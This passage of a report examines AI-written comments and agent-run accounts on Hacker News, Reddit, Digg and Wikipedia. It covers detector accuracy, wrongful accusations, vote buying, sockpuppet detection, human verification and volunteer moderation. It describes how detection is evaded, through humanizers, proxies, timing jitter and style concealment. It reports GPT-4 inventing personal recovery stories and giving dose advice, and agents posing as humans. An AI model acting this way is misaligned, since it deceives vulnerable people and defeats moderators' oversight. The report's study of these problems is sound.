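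The share of AI is also probably higher among new accounts, whose names Hacker News shows in green, than among members who have posted for ten years. Readers who suspect a new account are therefore more likely to be right, but when they are wrong, they are unfair to the newcomers dang wants to keep.

Moderators can do better than readers by looking at a whole account. Suppose they act only when the same test flags at least five of an account's last twenty comments. If the errors were independent, this threshold would catch fewer than one human account in 20,000 and nearly every agent-run account. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because the test would repeatedly flag a person whose natural style resembles a model's.

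All of this assumes an accuser who can tell AI comments from human ones.

### How well people and detectors do

Most people are close to guessing when they try to recognise AI-made content. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of people judging text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were statistically better than chance. This test was somewhat harsh on studies with very few judges, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges. For example, two people who rated personal statements were right 97% and 99% of the time, but their results didn't count as better than chance.

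In one small study that Ramos covers, 21 women exchanged messages with a partner who might be a person or an AI. They judged which it was with 85% accuracy when the researchers had warned them about the AI and 52% when they hadn't. If that holds more widely, a forum could improve its members' judgement by telling them to expect agents, without letting them accuse anyone.

Heavy users of language models are much better at recognizing generated text, according to Wikipedia's guide to AI writing, and Hacker News presumably has many of them. Training is less effective than that experience; *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

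Their accusations still don't seem to follow the evidence in the text. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) used 25 million comments from Hacker News and Reddit to compare comments that drew accusations of AI use with similar ones that didn't. The features that statistically separate AI prose from human prose did not predict which human comments drew accusations. The paper concludes that the accusations serve mainly to police who belongs. This doesn't show what share of all accusations were wrong, but it suggests that something like dang's shill threshold applies here too. A member complained in shantnutiwari's *How do we handle the rise of low quality "This is LLM" comments?* that the accusation had become a way to express dislike of an article.

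Software is now far better than most people at recognising fully generated text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. At Carbon's rates, about 99% of flags would be right even if only 1% of comments came from AI.

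But the documents averaged 751 words, and a forum comment may be two sentences long. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of a set of newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Some of those articles may have come from AI, but if all were human and the same rate applied to comments, only about two-thirds of flags would be correct in the 1% case.

Text edited by AI is harder to detect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of Pangram on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals and 64% of the versions that a model had rewritten to improve the prose. After a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, had processed AI rewrites, Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, each flagged no more than 4% of the results.

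A university that allows AI editing but uses a detector that flags AI-edited text would be punishing students who had followed its rules. On Hacker News, flagging an edited comment is correct, since the guideline bans AI editing. But the detector would mainly catch members who hadn't tried to hide anything, because an operator who wanted an agent to pass as human could use a humanizer to evade it.

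Desai and colleagues' results also suggest a way to soften the ban. They asked models to judge separately who wrote a document's prose and who supplied its ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99% of the cases where an AI had written or edited a person's work. If a model could do this with short comments, moderators could allow the dyslexic member's corrected English and still remove comments whose ideas came from an AI.

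### What a false accusation costs

Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user, relied on writing as a child because she struggled to communicate in other ways. When she answered a stranger's question about mental health in three careful paragraphs, someone replied that AI had written them. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* found about a dozen instances over five months in which she defended herself against such accusations, some of which turned into harassment. It hurt her that people dismissed her effort without reading what she had written.

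Campbell stopped using long dashes and began to put mistakes into her writing on purpose, which she called "painful". Her case can't show how common this is, but it shows why counting wrong accusations understates the harm, because the same people can be accused repeatedly and careful writers learn to write worse. An operator can get the same mistakes from an agent just by instructing it to make them.

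A member who replied to dang in March wanted a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop". Hacker News could adopt it with little harm, because members could still flag a comment or email the moderators. The same rule would be much harder to defend on a forum where nobody reads the reports.

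## Digg and Reddit: false accounts, bought reputation and human verification

Members of a site like Reddit see vote totals but not who voted, so they can't examine a suspicious vote the way Hacker News readers can examine the text of a suspicious comment. False accounts can therefore influence what people read without writing anything that others could flag. In March 2026 Digg, a site for sharing and voting on links, shut down two months after its public relaunch, and its chief executive put much of the blame on bots. The same month, Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to show that a person was behind them.

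### How votes become rank and reputation

Nobody can read more than a small fraction of what people post on Reddit, so members sort posts and comments by voting them up or down. Reddit published its ranking code until 2017. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the code took the base-10 logarithm of the difference, then added one point for every 12.5 hours newer the post was. A post with 10 net votes ranked level with one that had 100 net votes and was 12.5 hours older, so the first ten votes raised a post's rank as much as the next ninety. Reddit may weigh votes differently now, but any site that keeps new posts near the top has to rely on a few early voters.

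Votes also add to the author's karma, which other members can see. Some communities turn away accounts that are new or have little karma. Karma earned in one community is visible in others, so people on a gardening forum can give some credit to a stranger whom people on a cycling forum found helpful.

All of this assumes that each vote comes from a different person, but in a Sybil attack one operator votes through many false accounts. Suppose a new post earns five honest votes in its first hour and its author adds twenty false ones. Under the old formula, going from 5 votes to 25 raises the post's score by 0.7 points, as if it were almost nine hours newer. More real members then see it, and some of them vote for it too. An attacker who votes early can therefore succeed with fewer votes than the honest members eventually cast.

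Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller that charges two cents an upvote, and estimates that about 40 cents' worth will bring a planted post into the upvote range of posts that chatbots quote. That is one vendor's advertised price, and Reddit's checks presumably catch some of the votes. Brands can also buy an old account with a history and karma that somebody else earned.

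People sold votes and accounts long before language models. An AI agent can make such an account more believable by posting ordinary comments between votes. It can spend six months answering questions about tomatoes, and earn karma for its answers, before its operator uses the account to sell anything.

### Linking accounts to one operator

Sockpuppet investigators try to show that one person controls several accounts. On Wikipedia, according to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013), people have used such accounts to dodge blocks, fake a majority and stack votes. Shared internet addresses are useful evidence, but operators can hide them behind residential proxies, as the suspected agent HermeneuticMind did. Most investigators can't see addresses, so they have to rely on the accounts' posting times and writing style.

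Timing can link accounts whose texts have nothing in common. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for hidden links between accounts on Moltbook, a network for AI agents, by dividing time into ten-minute windows. For each pair of accounts, it divided the number of windows in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. One pair was active together in 61 of 64 windows, a score of 0.953. Two people would rarely keep such similar hours, but two unrelated agents might if their software came with the same preset timer.

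*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) attributes four accounts to a single human operator. Together, the accounts posted 131,399 comments, nearly a third of all the activity the paper measured. The operator seems to have given them varied prompts, but a 12-second gap in their timing still pointed to coordination. Random delays, which the Zurich researchers used on r/changemyview, would make that gap harder to detect.

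Broad tests for false accounts can be misleading. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classed 66% of 174,458 agents as "puppets", meaning coordinated inauthentic accounts. Most had either made several posts less than a second apart or repeated near-identical text. Rapid posting shows that software runs an account, which is expected of an agent, and a single agent can repeat itself. The test for more than ten accounts posting in the same thread within five seconds flagged only 27 agents. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts upheld 94% of the labels, but the 66% is still a poor estimate of how many agents shared an operator.

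Agents do the most damage to evidence from writing style. A modern style test turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how much two lists differ in direction. Gupta and Ishihara calibrated one on 2,144 Amazon reviewers in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026). The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people, and the threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.26. Given one pair of each kind, the test would rate the same-author pair as closer about 96% of the time.

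Those reviews ran to about 700 words, but *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) notes that style tests struggle with the short texts typical of sockpuppet cases, and that writers can easily evade the tests. Even a much better test wouldn't work for searching a whole site, because there are too many pairs of accounts to compare. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one pair in a thousand would produce 50,000 false links. Style tests are more useful for checking accounts that somebody already suspects.

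Strangers who use the same model may now look like one person. Gupta and Ishihara asked six models to imitate individual reviewers. Most of the models produced text that differed clearly from the human writing, and each of these seemed to have words and phrases it tended to repeat. If Wikipedia's editors applied the 2005 ruling on indistinguishable accounts to style alone, they could punish people whose only connection is using the same chatbot.

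One operator can also give each account its own writing style, though the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people. Established style tests rejected the imitations, some more reliably than they rejected real writing by other people. Gemini 3 Pro, the best mimic among Gupta and Ishihara's six models, had copied many sentences and phrases from the samples.

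But someone running sockpuppets only needs the accounts to sound different from each other, not like particular people. That is closer to hiding a style than to copying one, and models are better at hiding. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning were good at concealing an author's traits and less good at reproducing them. Gupta and Ishihara cite attacks that succeeded up to 92% of the time at hiding an author's style and up to 78% at impersonating someone. None of this work tested one operator with dozens of personas on a live forum. Such an operator could also switch between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

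Investigators of influence campaigns have the same trouble with groups of accounts. They used to look for many accounts pushing the same content at the same time. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussions on Telegram, points out that language models make such signals easy to avoid. It also cites an experiment in which detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models. Coordinated behavior also doesn't prove that anyone planned it, since honest people post similar content at the same time when a meme spreads. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents can reproduce the patterns of real influence campaigns without direct human control.

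### Digg's relaunch and shutdown

Kevin Rose, who started Digg in 2004, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian. Ohanian knew that bots were a problem. In October 2025 he said on a podcast that much of the internet was "now just dead" and talked about the need for "proof of life" (Fortune, 2025). Digg ran for several months as early access for paying users, then opened to everyone in January 2026 and closed two months later (PC Gamer, 2026).

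In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that as soon as the beta launched, spammers noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a post there could push a website up the search results. Within hours the team was dealing with what he called "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts". Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used outside vendors as well as its own tools, but "none of it was enough". Mezzell argued that a site that can't trust its votes and comments has lost the foundation of a community platform.

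Digg was an unusually good target for false accounts. It still had the search ranking it had earned when it was popular, but it had few real votes to outnumber the false ones and little record of ordinary behaviour for moderators to compare new accounts with. An established forum has votes from millions of real members and years of such records.

Bots probably weren't the whole reason Digg closed. Mezzell also wrote that Digg had underestimated people's loyalty to the communities they already had. In a post on X quoted by Daily Dot, the company attributed the layoffs to not having found "the right product-market fit". A company laying off staff has some reason to prefer an explanation that would have hurt any similar site. Mezzell gave no figures for false votes or real members, and he didn't distinguish AI agents from simpler bots. His account is good evidence that Digg couldn't control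 its bots, but weaker evidence that it would have survived without them.

Digg's entry fee may have deterred spammers, since Mezzell dated the flood to the beta launch, after the months of paid access. The fee is the sort of pricing that Grimmelmann described. But a small site behind a fee also had less to offer spammers, so the fee itself may not have kept them away.

### Reddit's labels and checks

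Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its new measures on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". The name tag is an [App] label for accounts that use automation in ways Reddit permits. Apps built on Reddit's own Developer Platform already had labels on their content, and Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that labels would appear on account profiles from 31 March. Developers can also register other automated accounts. Some accounts run by people may get the label, and PPC Land (2026) gives the example of a moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for repetitive tasks.

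An operator who wants an agent to pass as human won't register it. To find such accounts, Reddit looks for signs of automation, such as how fast an account posts, and may then ask for confirmation that a person is behind the account. Huffman said these checks would be rare and wouldn't affect most users. An agent that keeps to a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did on Wikipedia, might never trigger one.

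Reddit also planned to make reporting easier and to use members' comments calling out suspected bots. So a comment that seems to break r/changemyview's rule against accusations could help Reddit find the suspected account. Some members worried that people would call their opponents bots to trigger checks on them. PPC Land found no specific safeguard against this in Huffman's post. People could misuse private reports in the same way.

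Reddit described three ways for a suspected account to pass:

- **Passkeys:** the owner unlocks a phone, computer or security key, often with a face or fingerprint, and the device sends Reddit a cryptographic reply. Reddit never receives the fingerprint. Huffman called this a good start but conceded that it shows only that "a human probably did something".
- **Biometric services:** an outside company confirms that the user is a distinct person without giving Reddit a name. Huffman's example was World ID, which can involve an iris scan.
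- **Government ID:** an outside company checks a document. Reddit uses this where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia, and Huffman called it the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option.

Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit would start with on-device verification and was still considering World ID. Accounts that fail may face restrictions.

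None of this stops a person from posting text written by a model. Huffman acknowledged that AI-written posts "can feel off", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, but he left it to voters and moderators to deal with them. Individual communities can still ban them, as r/changemyview does.

These rules might not have stopped the Zurich experiment. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, so someone was always available to unlock a phone for a passkey check, and one researcher could have done this for all 34 accounts. World ID could have revealed that the same person was behind them, but only if Reddit limited how many accounts each person could verify. If the team had found 34 people willing to verify one account each, the account that posed as a survivor of statutory rape would still have counted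 as a verified human.

### What Reddit catches

Reddit published several figures in 2026 on the scale of the problem.

| Reddit's figure | Date announced |
|---|---|
| 100,000 accounts removed a day, on average | 25 March 2026 |
| Nearly 2 million inauthentic votes revoked a day | 16 June 2026 |
| Up to 23 million views of spam prevented a day | 16 June 2026 |
| 25,000 spam posts and comments caught a day in the first quarter | 6 July 2026 |

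The first figure is a long-standing rate, as PPC Land noted in a correction, so it isn't evidence of a new surge or crackdown. The June figures come from Huffman's post for Reddit's 21st anniversary, which PPC Land (2026) covered. All four count what Reddit caught, so without an estimate of what it missed, they can't show whether Reddit is succeeding.

Buyers seem to lose little money when Reddit removes false votes. At two cents each, 2 million votes cost $40,000, split among everyone who bought them. Reddit may also remove a false vote only after it has lifted a post to where real members see it, and their votes will then keep the post there.

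Much of the recent spam on Reddit is written for chatbots rather than for the site's members. Google and OpenAI both have deals to use Reddit's content, and chatbots often cite it as the opinion of ordinary people. Marketers therefore plant posts for chatbots to repeat, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. One marketer, Shanzila Ahmed, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day (*Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, carried by The Star, 2026). Reddit had since taken some of the posts down. Her answer was to "keep pushing out good new content", so that chatbots would always have something to cite.

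Ahmed also said that some customers in niche industries had got into chatbots' answers by creating and moderating their own subreddits. This bypasses the community, because a company that moderates the forum where people discuss its products can remove any member who objects.

OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) records a flood of promotional posts in r/biohackers, a health forum where people discuss supplements and self-experimentation. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that the subreddit's moderators blamed vendors of peptides and hormone treatments and confined both subjects to weekly threads. The restriction also stopped members with honest questions about these subjects from starting their own threads.

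In July Reddit said that it was looking for suspicious signals when someone creates an account, and using language models to find coordinated behaviour that older systems had missed. It reported that members' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. Bloomberg compared this with a year earlier, whereas Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, compared it with the previous three months. Reddit was measuring exposure only to the spam it could recognise, so the figure may leave out planted posts that read like a satisfied customer's.

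By the autumn Reddit was restricting software's access to the site. It said it would end its RSS feeds, which let other programs fetch new posts, on 13 November, citing scraping and automated abuse. According to the schedule for bots quoted by Heer (2026) in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Reddit will start cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and end public access to its programming interface in March, by which time bots should have moved to the Developer Platform. On 29 October Huffman said that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*).

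The move to the Developer Platform resembles Wikipedia's system of registered bots and should make honest automation easier to trace. It does much less against agents that operate an ordinary web browser, because they don't need the programming interface. Ending RSS does even less against false posts, because a feed only lets software read. Jeff Johnson, a developer quoted in *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026), asked why Reddit didn't tighten its existing limits on feeds instead. He said he would have to close the subreddit where he helped his customers. Reddit also sells its data and makes nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it has reasons to control access that are unrelated to fake members.

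As of early November, Novaknown reported, Reddit still asked for proof of a person only when it already suspected that there wasn't one.

### The case for personhood credentials

An agent's operator can pass a check like Reddit's passkey prompt in a few seconds by unlocking a phone, then leave the agent to post for months. Reddit could check more often, but that would annoy real members and still wouldn't show who wrote the next comment.

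A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a person whom the issuer hasn't already counted. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that to get a World ID, a person has their face and irises photographed by a metal sphere called an Orb, which confirms that they are a unique human. In a well-designed system, the holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a code that stays the same whenever that person returns but differs from the code any other site receives. Reddit could tell that fifty accounts belonged to one person without learning the person's name, but it couldn't match those accounts to the person's account on Digg.

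Friedman and Resnick proposed something close to this in 2001. To remedy the distrust of newcomers in their model, they suggested free pseudonyms that users couldn't replace. Banned users then couldn't return under a new name, and honest newcomers wouldn't be distrusted because of other people's misconduct.

Personhood credentials also avoid most of the problems with detection. Moderators could limit how many accounts each person has. They wouldn't have to decide whether a machine wrote a three-sentence comment, or whether two accounts sound alike because they share an operator or only because they use the same model.

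People can lend or sell their credentials, though. Suppose a marketer pays 20 people $20 each to use theirs. For $400, the marketer gets 20 votes on every planted post, which over a thousand posts is 40 cents a post, the same as Novaknown's estimate of today's price. If Reddit caught the group after ten posts and permanently banned the credentials, each post would have cost $40. Credentials therefore do little without a way to detect false votes, but they could make each detection much more expensive for the attacker.

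### The objections

Several members told Huffman that they would leave Reddit if it ever required ID, whatever the technical safeguards. Reddit says that its checks won't connect an account to a real name. Members have to take that on trust, and those with the most to lose may be the least willing to. Huffman wrote in June that pseudonymity "can create safety, honesty, and participation". Someone describing an abusive partner may decide not to post if they fear that an iris scan could be traced back to them, even if Reddit keeps its promise.

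Sites can also mistake people for bots. Reddit had about 121 million daily users at the end of 2025, so if it wrongly suspected one in 10,000 of them on a given day, it would challenge about 12,000 people. One member described losing an Instagram account after the site took her for a bot. She sent in videos of herself, which didn't help, and found no human to appeal to. She could at least have opened another account. A scheme of irreplaceable names would prevent that, which would make bans work on cheats but also make wrongful bans much worse. Any site that adopts such a scheme needs people to handle appeals.

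An issuer also gains a lot of power over who can take part. Some people live far from an Orb, and others will refuse to let a company scan their eyes. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, cofounded World, so he has a stake both in the models that make fake people easy to create and in a product for telling real people from fake ones. World ID may still work well, but commercial adoption isn't strong evidence that it does, because Torpey reports that some of the first financial firms to try its check for Zoom calls had bought World's cryptocurrency, either directly or through their crypto arms. A site that accepted credentials from several competing issuers would depend less on any one of them, but someone could then collect a credential from each and count as several people.

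These drawbacks are easier to justify for votes than for comments. Voting mostly depends on each person having only one vote, and a credential can enforce that even if an agent casts it. But readers of a life story care whether it happened to the person telling it, which no credential can show. Reddit could let anyone post without a check and rank posts using only votes from verified people, one account each. Members who refused to have their eyes scanned could still tell their stories but would have no say in the ranking. If they were mostly the people with the strongest reasons for privacy, the ranking would favour everyone else's tastes.

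## Volunteer moderators: what interviews and rule changes show

Reddit may check whether a person is behind a suspicious account, but it lets each community decide whether that person may post AI-generated text. Volunteer moderators must enforce that decision. Researchers can count the rules moderators publish, but they know much less about how often moderators catch AI text or mistakenly remove a person's writing. Most of the evidence on that comes from moderators' own reports.

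### The first year after ChatGPT

In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 Reddit moderators who together looked after more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2025). The researchers looked for communities that restricted AI-generated content, so the interviews can't show what Reddit moderators thought in general. The interviews also cover an early period, when models often invented sources and wrote in a style that many moderators believed they could recognise.

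Ten of the 15 moderators said that AI posts defeated the purpose of a community where people came to hear from other people. On r/WritingPrompts, where members write stories to practise, a moderator said that members who feed the prompt to ChatGPT get no practice. Nine complained about the quality of AI posts. Moderators of r/AskHistorians, which gives in-depth answers to questions about history, worried about fake citations that made an answer look well researched. Eight had seen malicious uses. On r/news, someone had tried to sway a story using accounts that had built up karma through automated comments.

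A moderator of a political subreddit said that members accused each other of using AI because a comment might be AI-generated. The moderator considered these accusations uncivil, and they could arise even if nobody had posted AI text.

Most of the moderators looked for telltale phrases or patterns. Six also checked the account's history for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Others relied on knowing their subject, like the r/museum moderator who would be suspicious of a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of. Six pasted posts into AI detectors but didn't fully trust the results. One detector that r/WritingPrompts tried flagged every poem. Three years later, a moderator of r/biohackers still described much of the search for planted marketing as "pattern recognition", according to Tech Newsday.

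The moderators knew that a false accusation could drive a member away. On r/explainlikeimfive they might watch an account for a while before banning it, and a moderator of r/changemyview said they always tried to talk to the user. This care takes time. An r/AskHistorians moderator noted that people can paste in an AI answer very quickly, while a moderator has to read all of it. Three of the 15 moderators said AI had added to their workload, though nobody measured how many hours it added.

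Seven moderators said that AI posts had become rarer once members knew the rules. Some people may have meant well and stopped when told, but moderators would also see fewer AI posts if people got better at hiding them. Most of those interviewed were confident in their methods, but Lloyd and colleagues didn't test whether that confidence was justified. Their summary of the interviews lists both r/changemyview moderators as having low concern. A little over a year later, the Zurich researchers began posting on that forum, and its moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

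### Which communities wrote rules

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (*AI Rules?*, 2024) collected the published rules of Reddit's public communities in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They used a language model to identify rules about AI, after revising its instructions until its labels closely matched human labels on a sample. To measure change, they compared the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections.

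| Subreddits with a rule about AI | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% (2,278) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of forums with AI rules doubled in 16 months, but such rules were still rare outside the biggest forums. More than half of the rules banned AI outright, while 18% asked for disclosure. Nearly half dealt with images. Only 7% mentioned text and 3% bots, so the count is a poor guide to how communities would treat an agent that writes comments. It also leaves out rules that simply ban bots, because a bot doesn't have to use AI, so it misses some communities that had already excluded agents.

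Rules on AI were much more common in some kinds of communities than in others. Among subreddits with published rules, the figures imply that about 20% of those about art had a rule on AI, compared with 17% of those about celebrities and about 2% of those for social support.

Lloyd and colleagues don't take this to mean that support groups are unconcerned. Moderators usually write a rule after an incident exposes a disagreement, and members of a close-knit group may agree enough that they never need one. Members may also not have noticed the AI replies. An AI-made picture in an art forum is likely to start an argument, but a few sympathetic sentences under a post about addiction may go unnoticed.

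### Support that follows the norms

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* tested how well AI replies would fit into such groups. The researchers had GPT-4 answer 17,341 requests for help from five subreddits about recovery from opioid use, all written before ChatGPT existed. They never posted the answers. A second model then judged whether each answer followed norms gathered from the subreddits' rules, from comments that members had voted up or down, and from earlier research.

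GPT-4 respected the poster's anonymity in 94% of its answers and acknowledged their struggles or achievements in 75%. But it broke the norm against prescriptive guidance in 35%, for example by recommending doses. Moderators could remove those answers under their existing rules.

They would have more trouble with the 30% of answers in which GPT-4 followed the norm of sharing lived experience by making up its own recovery from addiction. In one answer it claimed to have quit "subs" (Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction) and to share the poster's frustration. In another it recommended a lower dose based on one it said it had taken. Experts who reviewed 50 of the exchanges also found answers that were inappropriately supportive. When a poster wanted to stop taking their medication, GPT-4 called the feeling "completely valid" and didn't mention the risks.

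GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may invent experiences more or less often. The test also doesn't measure how many such replies people post. But whatever the rate, a moderator who reads a convincing story of recovery can't tell from the text whether it happened. The paper suggests labeling some posts, such as those asking for lived experience, to discourage AI replies. This would help with members who use a chatbot because they want to be useful, but it wouldn't stop an agent whose operator ignores the label.

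### The people moderators get wrong

Sarah Gilbert, the Cornell researcher who questioned the Zurich experiment, also moderates r/AskHistorians. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026), she writes that members increasingly accuse each other of being AI or using it. The forum does get AI-powered bots, but members rarely accuse them. They often accuse real experts, including a famous historian who had taken part for years. Many of the accused are learning English, especially people from former Commonwealth countries, and others have disabilities.

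The moderators remove every public accusation that someone is a bot. Gilbert says they too have mistaken real people for bots and banned them. Members can appeal, but she has seen people withdraw from the community after being wrongly flagged.

She gives no counts, and the true number of wrongful bans is probably higher than the moderators know, since they are unlikely to hear from people who leave without appealing. Still, her account is more credible because she is admitting her own team's errors. It also fits a warning from the 2023 interviews by Lloyd and colleagues, who expected moderators' detection habits to harm newcomers, minorities and people writing in a second language the most. They found that most of the moderators seemed unaware of this risk.

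r/AskHistorians has tried to leave room for some of these people. In 2023 one of its moderators gave the example of an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it, and called this "perfectly viable" because the ideas were the expert's own. The forum's policy still allows some use of AI. In return, its moderators have to work out whose ideas are in an answer as well as whether a model produced the wording.

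### Rules that replace judgement

In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit for sharing free software, stopped accepting software that contains AI, was built with it or is meant to work with it. According to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026), a project must also be at least a year old, with an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The person posting it needs a Reddit account that is at least a year old and has contributed significantly.

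Most of these requirements are easier to check than whether somebody used AI, but they also exclude many people who didn't use it. One developer had maintained a package for nine years without AI, and more than 300 GitHub users had starred it, but it no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed. New projects are in a worse position, because a programmer who might post on r/opensource to find contributors now needs to have some before posting.

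r/opensource told people who don't write in English to "find a different community" because its moderators couldn't tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. That rule would exclude the German expert whose translated answer r/AskHistorians would accept. Another r/opensource moderator objected to the rule and its tone, and said they had learned of the changes from moderation notifications. So the rule didn't come from a discussion among all the moderators, let alone the members.

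The moderators' time is part of the explanation. They estimated that they received 20 messages a day from people asking for exceptions after trying to post. At five minutes each, answering them would take nearly 12 hours a week. Anyone who sends such a message now gets a permanent ban, which saves the volunteers time but also punishes a developer who politely asks about a mistake. Mistakes are likely because applying the AI ban requires judgement. The moderator who announced it said there was no "objective" way to apply it.

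A rule can also burden honest members much less. The social network Mastodon consists of independently run servers, and in August 2026 one of them, datasci.social, added the rule "Only human users". Szell (2026), who announced the change, wrote that AI bots had increased attempted sign-ups by more than 1,000% over the previous few weeks. Szell doesn't explain how the server identified the bots or give the number of attempts, so the increase could be a few dozen or many thousands.

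Szell expected the bots to ignore the rule, but an operator might read it. The rule also gives the administrators a clear reason to remove an agent without having to show that it did harm, and it doesn't require human members to do anything differently.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Many Reddit moderators already use Automoderator, or Automod, a program that scans new posts and acts on those that match its settings. Moderators can set it to hold posts that contain certain words, for instance, or that come from new accounts. It applies these settings literally, so a filter for "discount code" will catch a spammer but also a member complaining about spam.

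Reddit's newer tool, Rules Hub, uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks a rule as the moderators intended it, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Moderators write the rule in ordinary language and choose whether the system enforces it automatically. They also choose whether a post that breaks the rule is queued for a person to review, filtered or removed. They can preview a rule's effects before switching it on and check logs afterwards.

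Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities, then opened it to all newly created ones in August 2026. It plans for Rules Hub and related tools to eventually take over enforcement from Automod. But Android Authority reports that Reddit didn't yet consider Rules Hub ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Those communities are also the most likely to have AI rules.

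Newcomers could benefit, because Reddit acknowledges that they face "invisible barriers", such as minimum karma and account age, and wants communities to rely on these less as its detection improves. In *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, Hutchinson (2026) warns that automation may also produce more false positives, because moderators will be further removed from the posts. A newcomer might then get past the karma filter but have a model misclassify their first post. Rules Hub also doesn't solve the problem of recognising AI text in short comments.

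### What the written rules leave out

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that this kind of tool can weaken a community's control over its own rules. Moderators learn what a rule should say partly by applying it to awkward cases, and they would get less practice at this with the tool. They might also start wording rules to suit the model. If they kept the model's instructions secret to make evasion harder, members could no longer see the rule in force. The model's developer can also give it instructions that take priority over the community's.

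This is an argument about what could happen, and the paper doesn't measure the effect in any community. Fieldwork by Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, supports the paper's premise that written rules are a poor guide to how moderators behave. They spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members from 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms. In all 13, moderators relaxed the written rules at certain times or in certain places. A Discord group about UFOs banned spam and personal attacks but had a channel where members could insult each other for hours, as long as they avoided racist slurs and bullying.

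Moderators could describe an exception like that to a model, but other decisions depended on what they knew about the people involved. In one subreddit, a long-standing member wrote "snitches get stitches" during a heated argument. A senior moderator didn't think the member meant it as a threat but had seen the phrase start fights before, so she or he removed the comment and didn't issue a warning. A model that had only the rules and the comment would have had little basis for removing the comment or for deciding against a warning.

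Some of the researchers worked for Jigsaw, a Google unit developing AI moderation tools, so they had an interest in finding uses for such tools. Yet they report that moderators weren't asking for automatic removal. At a workshop with nine moderators, several independently sketched a tool that would summarise a user's history, including recent posts and earlier warnings, so that a person could decide faster. Jigsaw built a tool that scores comments against a community's own guidelines, but deployed it with professional safety teams instead of volunteers because of concerns about misuse.

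The objection is weaker for routine spam. A moderator learns little from deleting yet another advertisement, and many of the moderators Abonizio and colleagues spoke with said the most meaningful part of the job was coaching well-meaning members, which they had too little time to do. One moderator, from an area prone to natural disasters, would accept even an overzealous AI during a hurricane, when the whole team might lose its connection.

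Reddit could measure whether automation gives volunteers more time for coaching or just leaves them with more appeals. It could compare similar communities with and without Rules Hub, counting how often moderators reverse a removal and how many newcomers post again after their first post is removed.

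## Communities that admit agents on conditions

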